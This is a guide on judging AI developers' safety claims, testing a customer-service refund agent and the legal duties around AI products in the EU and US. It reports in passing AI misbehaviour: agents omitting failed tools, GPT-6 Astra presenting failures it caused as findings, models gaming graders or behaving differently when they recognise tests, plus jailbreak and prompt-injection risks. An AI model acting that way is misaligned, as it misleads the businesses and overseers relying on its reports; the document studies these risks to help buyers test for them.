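| AISI | Simulated attacks and research tasks, plus tests of the chain of thought in limited time | Did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and makes no claim about how well monitoring works overall |
| Apollo Research | Three days with a near-final version, including two with high-volume access and a visible chain of thought | Low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence |
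| SecureBio | Pre-release versions with and without trained refusals, and two versions with safeguards | Was unsure whether Astra's best answer on evading DNA screening would work in practice |
| Gray Swan | A version with safeguards, against 1,810 existing attacks | Gives an estimated success rate for those attacks only |

Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra's weaknesses. A criminal who studies Astra might succeed more often than the published rate of 8.5%. SecureBio provided a useful check on OpenAI's reported score of 55.8% on SecureBio's virology test by scoring Astra itself, and got 57.8% after leaving out the questions Astra refused. Similar scores on the same questions do not show whether a written test can measure someone's ability to make a weapon.

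Outside testers can also support a developer's overall rating. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Independent evidence is valuable here because the rating restricts the company but also advertises a powerful product. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. AISI considers this evidence for the Critical rating. The models had some advantages: their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given them extra access. Even so, the result makes it less likely that OpenAI exaggerated the danger.

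Formal audits are at an early stage. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so some auditors may start before the standards exist. For now, a buyer should treat these audits as a promise, and ask each developer what its auditor will examine and whether customers will see the findings. An audit of internal controls could show that a company follows its own procedures, but it would not measure how often the model makes a particular error, such as misreading an insurance policy.

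### Why developers withhold details

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. OpenAI does not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because users may not yet have protection against the flaws. It also withholds the scenarios it uses to plan for biological attacks because they could help an attacker, though it showed them to selected outside experts. Publishing details of a model's design and training would help competitors. Keeping test questions private can also protect the tests, because a published question may end up in the next model's training data.

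Critics reply that companies withhold far more than these reasons justify. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, and Stanford HAI concludes that openness currently depends on how much each company chooses to value it. IBM is an imperfect comparison because it does not sell a model with Astra's hacking abilities. But the security argument cannot explain every gap, since disclosing the number of tasks in OpenAI's office test, or whether the company tested GPT-5.4 Pro separately, would not help anyone build a weapon.

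Showing hazardous details only to vetted outsiders is a reasonable compromise, provided that they can publish their conclusions freely. The GPT-5.4 Pro post, co-written by Mahajan, suggests that developers could share safety tests in a similar way, through trusted-access programmes, so that researchers can compare models directly. A customer can similarly ask for sample sizes, test conditions and results for the exact product under a confidentiality agreement. A developer's refusal to share such harmless details is a reason for caution.

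### How much weight each kind of claim deserves

Developers are unlikely to fabricate claims in a system card, partly because some false statements can bring legal penalties. Honest mistakes, weak tests and choices that make the model look better are more common. The grades below are starting points for judging a claim about the model, before the customer considers whether the claim applies to its own product.

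| Kind of claim | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports a specific failure or weakness | Very high | It has little to gain from inventing one. The problem may be more common than the example suggests. |
| An outside tester shows that the model can do something dangerous | High | One well-documented success proves that it is possible under those conditions. |
| The developer describes which safeguards apply to a product | High, if current | Customers can check much of this themselves, but the arrangements change. |
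| A new model beats the developer's previous one by a wide margin on the same test | Fairly high | Many faults in a test affect both models. Contamination and test awareness may not. |
| The model does well on new or unpublished questions | Fairly high | It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, although outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. |
| A capability is below a danger threshold | Moderate | The model may be able to do more with better tools, more time or more effort. |
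| Outside testers found no serious problem | Moderate to low | The weight depends on their access, their time and their freedom to publish. |
| The model does well on an old public test | Low | It may remember the answers. |
| The model rarely misbehaves in staged tests that it often recognises | Low | It may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. |
| The developer calls its model the safest or most aligned in the world | Very low | There is no agreed measure, and the developer may not have tested its rivals. |
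| The documents do not mention the subject | None | Silence is not evidence of safety or danger. The customer has to ask or test. |

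## What should an organisation test for itself?

A developer cannot test a product it has never seen. When OpenAI evaluated Astra, it did not have any customer's instructions, order database or refund rules, or know which permissions the customer's engineers would grant. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes how a fault changes as the system around the model grows. A model on its own might invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might send the wrong refund or falsely claim to have sent one.

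Comparisons between developers' models don't test the customer's own product either. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes on computer tasks than any rival model it tested. To make the comparison fairer, OpenAI used a generic agent set-up, without the confirmation policy and command reviewer that its users normally get. A customer's product will have different tools and instructions from that set-up.

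### High on a benchmark index, below standard at work

The research organisation Epoch AI has argued for testing models on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, and for repeating the tests as models improve. In October 2026, it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and research planning. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each with 65% of the marks.

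Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, had the two highest scores in November on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on Epoch's own tasks, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark results diverge from performance on real work because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models towards them. An average can also hide differences between subjects. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, it was three points behind Fable on software engineering.

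Epoch's results are specific to its own work, and the models might do better or worse for another employer. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the GDPx benchmark, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A company that handles refunds might care more about that result than about research skills, but it would still need to try both models on its own cases.

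### A test plan for a refund agent

A hypothetical retailer has an agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, that reads 40,000 customer emails a month. The agent looks up the order, writes a reply and can issue a refund of up to $50 without approval, but passes larger claims to staff. If it sent a wrong refund in response to 1% of emails, the retailer would make 400 mistaken payments a month and lose up to $20,000.

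The retailer can plan its tests by checking whether each failure in the Astra card could happen in its own inbox. It can start with OpenAI's simulated office, where Astra's two most common failures with the confirmation policy on were data leaks and unauthorised transactions. The refund agent could cause both. The retailer should not count on the confirmation policy, however, because nobody is there to confirm the agent's actions when it answers emails overnight.

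The plan should also cover false reporting and, since anyone can write to the agent, prompt injection. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that needed a search tool, made the tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. The retailer can run a similar test by switching off the refund system and checking whether the agent still promises refunds. It can spend less time testing whether customers can simply order the agent to ignore its rules, because Astra resisted 99.99% of such attempts in OpenAI's tests.

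Other risks are missing from the card because they depend on the retailer's business. The agent has to apply the returns policy correctly, including its exceptions for sale items and late parcels. Some customers will lie about a delivery or split a $120 claim into three of $40. Some customers will attach photographs of damaged goods, but OpenAI's image tests concern requests that the model should refuse. The retailer also needs to check whether the agent treats people equally, for example by sending it the same complaint in fluent and in broken English.

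The retailer can skip tests on biological weapons, attacks on browsers, AI research and advice to clinicians, since the agent's job involves none of them. A pharmacy using the same software would have to include medical questions in its tests.

### Making the test realistic

Singapore AISI advises testers to use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, while keeping the test away from live services. For the retailer, this means sending emails to a copy of the agent that reads a copy of the order database. A dummy payment system records each refund without paying it. It should sometimes time out or return a garbled response, as real payment systems do.

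The retailer needs two sets of emails. A random sample of last year's mail, with names and addresses replaced, gives an estimate of how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. A second set of deliberately difficult emails helps find weaknesses. Mixing the two sets would produce a failure rate that describes neither.

Staff have already decided what to do about last year's emails, so the retailer can use their decisions as a first answer key. Some of those decisions will be wrong, so two experienced employees could independently decide 200 of the cases again. Where the two disagree, the retailer should clarify its policy before counting the agent's answers as mistakes.

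A language model can produce more test cases by varying real ones. Singapore AISI recommends checking such cases with experts and against real user records, because good test data is harder to create than it looks. Invented complaints may be too tidy, with a correct order number and one clear request, while a real customer may forward a long thread and ask about two parcels at once.

A sensible first step is to run the agent on about 50 emails and read everything it did. Some apparent failures will turn out to be faults in the test. In Epoch's work, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A retailer could likewise blame its agent for failures caused by a dummy database that rejects valid order numbers.

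### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the agent handles n emails without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A failure rate higher than this would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

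| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a month at that rate, in 40,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% | 2,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 60 |

Fifty clean trials may impress a manager who watches a demonstration, but they are compatible with thousands of errors a month.

A test that produces only a few failures leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If the agent fails twice in 200 trials, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. For the retailer, that is between about 50 and 1,400 failures a month.

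Comparing two versions of the agent takes even more work. A standard approximation for the number of trials needed for each version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the retailer needs about 2,300 trials for each version. A rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 280. Running both versions on the same emails often reduces these numbers, because the tester can concentrate on the emails where the results differ.

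All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future work. If the retailer makes 300 test emails by rewording 30 complaints ten times each, and the agent always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test has only 30 independent trials. Finding no errors would then support an error rate below about 10%, not 1%. A random sample of spring emails may also differ from those sent in December, when parcels are late and customers are buying presents for other people.

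The formulas fail most badly against attackers who adapt. A fraudster who finds one wording that works will send it again, and perhaps sell it to others. The success rate of attacks could then rise from zero to nearly 100% overnight, even if 2,000 earlier attempts by other attackers had failed. The retailer should therefore have a few skilled people attack the agent over several days, changing their approach as they see its replies. The most useful result is a description of the best attack they found and how long it took to find, since a success rate would depend mostly on how many failed attempts they made first.

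Limits outside the model protect the retailer from the attacks its testers miss. The payment system could allow one automatic refund per order, reject any refund above $50 and stop all refunds when the day's total is far above normal. Ordinary software enforces these limits the same way each time, so a few dozen tests should be enough. An engineer can try a refund of $50.01, two refunds on one order, and a refund sent twice because the first request timed out.

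### Checking the graders

The retailer needs a way to mark thousands of results. Singapore AISI considers human judgement the most reliable method but too slow to use for everything. Fixed rules suit objective questions, such as whether the refund matched the amount in the answer key. These rules should check the payment record as well as the email, because an agent can describe a refund that it never made. For tone or clarity, the retailer could use a second language model as a grader, but it can be inconsistent and may share the biases of the system it marks.

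Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will value, whether or not it is what the user wanted. This is one writer's opinion, but the retailer can easily guard against the risk by using a grader from another developer and comparing that grader's marks with those of its own staff.

A random sample works poorly for that comparison when failures are rare. In 200 replies with a failure rate of 1%, staff would expect to find only two failures, too few to estimate what share the grader misses. It is better to plant errors in 100 replies and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 80, it probably misses about a fifth of similar failures. A run of 2,000 trials in which it flags no failures would then support a failure rate below about 0.19%, instead of the 0.15% supported if the grader missed nothing. False alarms matter less, provided that a person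 reads every reply the grader flags.

### A limited trial with staff

Even a careful simulation leaves things out, so the next step is a trial on real mail. At first, the agent drafts replies and proposes refunds, and staff decide whether to approve them. A trial on 5% of the mail would give the retailer 2,000 cases in a month without letting the agent spend any money.

Staff may start approving drafts out of habit, particularly if the first few hundred are good. The retailer can check for this by adding a few drafts it knows are wrong. If reviewers approve half of them, their approvals are weak evidence that the agent is right, and human review will not be a strong control after launch either.

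The trial also lets the retailer compare the agent fairly with its current service. Some employees could answer a sample of the same emails without seeing the agent's drafts, and a colleague could mark both sets without knowing who wrote which. If staff send a wrong refund in 1.5% of cases, an agent that does so in 0.8% would be an improvement. The retailer should still compare the kinds of error, because an employee who misreads one order usually does less damage than an agent that misreads a rule and applies it all weekend.

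### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The retailer should write down its approval criteria before it sees any results. A project team that has worked for months and has a launch date approaching can find a reason to treat almost any failure as exceptional. The criteria need to define a failure, state how many failures the retailer will accept, and name the person who decides.

Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set thresholds when no universal standard exists. Some failures are unacceptable however well the system performs overall, so the organisation fixes each one it finds and tests again. For other failures, it can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or human performance.

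| Test | Origin | Cases | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds on ordinary mail | Repeats a risk in the card | 2,000 random past emails | No more than 12 |
| Requests for another customer's data | Repeats a risk in the card | 300 varied attempts | None succeeds |
| False promises when the refund system fails | Repeats a risk in the card | 300 emails, with several kinds of fault | None |
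| Hidden instructions in emails and attachments | Repeats a risk in the card | Three days with skilled testers who adapt | No data leak, and no payment beyond the software limits |
| Refund limits | Added | A few dozen boundary cases | All hold |
| Equal treatment | Added | 500 pairs of emails that differ only in name or style of English | Staff review every pair with different outcomes and find no pattern against one group |
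| Work under supervision | Added | 2,000 live emails | The agent makes no more wrong refunds than staff do on the same kind of mail |

The limit of 12 wrong refunds comes from the retailer's decision to accept a rate of at most 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the retailer would expect 20 wrong refunds in 2,000 emails and would see 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time. With only 300 emails, the retailer would have to allow no wrong refunds to get similar protection, and the agent with the 0.5% rate would pass only 22% of the time. The larger test is therefore worth the extra effort partly because it is less likely to reject a good product.

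In the equal-treatment test, the retailer should also send some emails twice without changing them, because a model can give different answers to the same message. Without this comparison, a tester might mistake ordinary variation for discrimination.

If the agent fails a test, the retailer should fix the problem and test again with new cases. Repeating the old ones would show only that the fix works on emails the engineers have already seen. The retailer should also keep some cases hidden from the team that writes the agent's instructions, since people who know the cases can write instructions to fit them.

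The share of cases that need no correction is a better approval criterion than the average mark. Hong and colleagues stress that a task with a score of 65% has still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. A customer reply with a friendly opening, the right order number and the wrong refund might earn two marks out of three but would still cost the retailer money.

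An organisation can also approve AI for only part of a job. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The retailer could let the agent answer questions about delivery dates while staff continue to approve refunds.

### What a small organisation can leave out

A shop that receives 400 emails a month does not need this whole programme. Its owner can read every draft for the first month, approve each refund, and keep doing so if it takes only a few minutes a day. If a person checks each payment, the shop can manage without an automated grader, a comparison of 2,300 trials per version or a precise estimate of a rare failure. Singapore AISI also recommends a small, focused sample for testers with few resources.

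The owner should still test the agent's permissions, because a mistake in them could affect every customer. In an afternoon, the owner can ask the agent for another customer's address, hide an instruction in an attachment, request a refund above the limit and find out how to switch the agent off. If a software firm supplies the product, the owner can ask for the firm's test results on the finished system and spend the time testing the agent with the shop's own returns policy and customer data, which the firm has probably not done.

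## What does the law require developers to hand over and customers to do?

Unless a contract or a law requires an AI developer to share its test results, customers depend on its goodwill to get them. In the EU, AI developers must give certain documents to companies that build products on their models. A company that only buys the finished product has no right to those documents, and it will have its own duties if it uses AI for sensitive decisions such as hiring. California requires large developers to publish safety information, and New York will do the same from January 2027. US federal agencies must ask for documents when they buy a language model.

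### Roles under the EU AI Act

A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on its role. The provider of a general-purpose model develops a model that can do many different tasks, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-6 Astra. A downstream provider builds a model into an AI system and supplies that system under its own name, as the software firm does with its claims product. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The insurer is a deployer, but the policyholder with the flooded kitchen is not, because the policyholder's use is personal.

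A firm can change role without noticing. If the insurer hires engineers to build its own claims agent on Astra, it becomes a downstream provider as well as a deployer, and gains a right to OpenAI's documentation. If it uses a general assistant to set life insurance premiums, it takes on much heavier duties, because the Act classes that use as high-risk. Other high-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one.

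Handling home insurance claims is not on the Act's list, so the claims agent is probably not high-risk. Other cases are harder to classify, and the European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to do so, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a customer the provider of a general-purpose model. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), the Commission's test is whether the customer has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). One sign of such a change is fine-tuning that takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

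Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the insurer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 claims letters of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five million times what the insurer would use.

### What developers must give to product builders

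Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation for downstream providers and keep it up to date. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those providers to meet their own legal duties, and it must include at least the items listed in Annex XII.

| Item in Annex XII | What the software firm can do with it |
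|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | Check that claims handling fits |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Write matching rules for insurers |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | Identify the model and the ways to buy it |
| 1(d) How the model works with outside hardware or software, where applicable | Plan the link to the claims database |
| 1(e) Versions of relevant software, where applicable | Avoid incompatible updates |
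| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Compare models, or estimate the hardware for one it will host |
| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Find out whether the model accepts photographs of damage |
| 1(h) Licence | Confirm that it may resell the product |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools | Build the product correctly |
| 2(b) Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Find out whether a long claims file will fit |
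| 2(c) Data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, including its type, origin and curation | Answer questions about privacy and copyright |

Some of this is information that many developers do not publish, such as the size and architecture in item 1(f).

None of the items is a test result, and a developer could supply all of them without disclosing an error rate, an attack success rate or the safeguards on a particular access route. The general duty to explain limitations may cover some of this, but the Act does not specify which tests or how much detail it requires.

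The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out a voluntary procedure that developers can follow to meet these duties. Its Model Documentation Form combines the items for customers with Annex XI's longer list for officials. According to the chapter's introductory note, the Form shows whether each item is intended for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Officials see their items only if the AI Office requests them and states a legal basis and a purpose. The table follows the Act's two lists.

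| Information | Must go to downstream providers? | Available to officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, release date, licence, architecture, size and formats | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | Yes | Yes |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, how the developer selected it, and checks for bias and unsuitable sources | No | Yes |
| Design choices and training methods | No | Yes |
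| Computing power, training time and energy use | No | Yes |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing, for models with systemic risk | No | Yes, under a separate chapter of the Code |

The last row would probably be the most useful to customers, but the Act reserves that information for officials. Customers therefore still get test results mainly from the public system card, even though the developer largely decides what goes in it.

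Developers that sign the Code also promise to publish contact details for downstream providers to use, and to supply additional information within 14 days of a request, except in exceptional circumstances. The promise covers only information necessary to integrate the model or comply with the Act, and the developer can still protect its trade secrets. If the software firm asks how many tasks were in the developer's office test, for example, it should explain why it needs the number, perhaps to set a limit on automatic payments.

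Signatories must update the documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model's release. The Code sets no deadline for telling existing customers about changes, so a product builder may have to ask for updates.

The insurer cannot use the 14-day rule itself, because the rule is a promise to companies that build AI systems. It has to ask the software firm, but the Act requires recipients to protect confidential information, so the firm may be unable to pass on what it received. The insurer should ask for a summary that the developer has approved for customers.

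Free, open-source models are mostly exempt from these documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A hospital that installs a smaller open-source model may therefore be able to get only the public model card.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the Commission. According to Mishcon de Reya, they have to list the largest public datasets and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected, and disclose whether they trained on their users' data. This is considerably more than OpenAI discloses in the Astra card, but it won't show whether a particular document was in the training set.

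### What customers must do when a use is high-risk

Suppose a software firm uses Astra to build a product that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys it. Hiring is a high-risk use, so Articles 25, 26 and 27 of the Act are relevant. None of them applies until December 2027 at the earliest, but an employer that signs a three-year contract now will still be using the product then.

Article 25 requires the software firm, as the provider of the high-risk system, to have a written agreement with OpenAI on the information, technical access and help that the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

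If the employer instead adapts a general office assistant to rank applicants, it becomes the provider itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the assistant's original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms could therefore leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and no right to this help, so the employer should read the terms before adapting the assistant. The amendments also allow suppliers that break these rules to be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

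Article 26 sets out the employer's duties as a deployer. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it poses a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
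- tell its workers before it uses such a system on them, and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them.

A recruiter who has ten seconds for each applicant and cannot change the ranking does not provide real oversight, even if the job description includes it.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt. Before first using a system, the deployers covered must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. They must then notify the authorities of the result. The 2026 amendments allow them to refer to a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating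 the analysis, and the AI Office has to provide a questionnaire.

A developer's card helps with only part of this assessment. The Astra card, for example, contains evidence on data leaks but has no bias section, so an insurer must test for itself whether its pricing treats disabled applicants unfairly. The European Union's amendments make such a test easier by letting deployers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data would work, subject to strict security and deletion rules.

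Retention periods differ by role, and the customer's period is the easiest to miss.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the model documentation | Developer that has signed the Code | 10 years after the model's release |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider of that system | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months |
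| Passages removed from documents published under the California or New York law | Developer | Five years |

Anthropic originally kept traffic on Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, so a deployer that relied on Anthropic's copy would have lost its logs five months too early. Other laws can lengthen or shorten the required retention periods, particularly where the logs contain personal data.

### Which EU duties apply now

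The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They left most other dates alone.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning to use AI competently | Providers and deployers | February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 |
| Annex XII documentation and the summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
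| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on public matters | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Articles 25 to 27 for listed uses such as hiring and credit | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
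| Articles 25 and 26 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Astra and Claude Fable 5 came out in 2026, so the documentation duties already apply to both.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the new rules for its category take effect is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption and have until August 2030 to comply. The employer's hiring product could stay exempt for years and then lose the exemption in a redesign, so the employer should ask the software firm which updates it would treat as significant.

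Older laws still apply during the delay. If the ranking product discriminates against women today, the employer can face a claim under equality law. Data protection law may already require an impact assessment.

### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version in March that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws cover frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and place extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

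The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every frontier developer to publish, with each new or substantially modified model, the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. Developers can put the information about each model in a system card, which is one reason these cards will continue to appear.

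A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, but wrong answers about flood cover would still fall below it.

Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. A developer could break these laws by claiming that its protections against biological weapons had passed tests they had failed. The laws would not normally cover an exaggerated claim about accuracy in office work, but general rules on deceptive advertising might.

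The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Customers cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but they keep their rights under other laws. The state can also penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones.

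New York requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so a customer may never see one.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for large developers on 10 November and announced an enforcement team a week later.

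In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to plan for both state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

### What federal agencies must ask for

US federal agencies have their own purchasing rules for language models. They are in memorandum M-26-04 from the Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which puts into practice an executive order on political bias. The order requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

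- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

An agency can ask for more if the planned use, such as a public chatbot, calls for it. It can request the vendor's bias tests and methods, the model's standing instructions, the types of output its filters restrict, and details of any training done outside the United States. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can also ask which filters, instructions or fine-tuning the vendor added. The insurer could usefully ask its software firm the same question.

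The memorandum applies to new contracts, and agencies should amend existing ones where practicable before extending them. It excludes national security systems and a contractor's incidental use of AI. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the Office extends it. Individual agencies have begun adding their own procedures. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff, sets documentation standards and contractual safeguards across the department.

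These requests concern truthfulness and bias, so an agency that buys an AI agent to process benefit claims still needs evidence about data leaks, wrong payments and security.

### Filling the gaps with a contract

A published card is not normally a warranty, which is a contractual promise about a product that gives the buyer a remedy if the promise proves untrue. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports an error rate of 3.0% on its office tasks, but it does not promise that a customer's rate will be as low. It can also change the card later. Many software contracts exclude promises made outside the signed agreement. A specific statement can still become binding if the contract incorporates it, or under some laws if the buyer relied on it, so the insurer's lawyers should check before assuming it has no legal force.

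The insurer is safer if it puts the promises it needs into its contract with the software firm.

| Term | What the insurer could ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice before the firm changes the model, its instructions, its permissions or the access route, with time to repeat the tests |
| Incident notice | A report within 24 hours of a wrong payment, a data leak or an alert from the developer's monitor |
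| Test evidence | Results for the finished product and for each new version, with sample sizes and failures |
| Audit rights | Access to the logs of its own claims, and permission to attack a test copy |
| Remedies | The right to suspend payments by the agent, leave without a penalty and recover specified losses |

Vought advises federal agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product under contract. Agencies should also identify the documentation requirements as material to payment, so they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Private buyers can copy both ideas.

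The software firm can only pass on what it receives. If OpenAI gives it a week's notice of a change, it cannot honestly promise the insurer 30 days' notice unless it can keep using the older version until then. The insurer should therefore ask to see the relevant terms between the two companies. It is unlikely to be able to inspect OpenAI directly, so it may have to accept an outside auditor's report on OpenAI while keeping stronger rights over the software firm.

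A small shop will probably lack the bargaining power to change standard terms. It can still choose a product with better terms, or refuse to give a product permissions that would be dangerous without such terms.

### Does a complete file show compliance?

A folder of documents from a supplier does not alone prove that a customer complies with the law, though some suppliers offer it as proof. California lets developers publish the required information in a system card, but publishing it is the developer's duty. Federal agencies have to request a card before they buy, and that request is only the start of their assessment.

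The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the 2026 amendments confirm that the Code creates no presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the Code can therefore still breach the Act, so a customer cannot prove its own compliance by storing the developer's documents.

Most of the customer's duties concern its conduct. Suppose that in 2028 the new rules cover the hiring product, and the employer has the Astra card, the software firm's instructions and a signed contract. The employer would still breach Article 26 if it never trained its recruiters and its system deleted the logs after 30 days. It does need the documents, because it cannot follow instructions it has not received.

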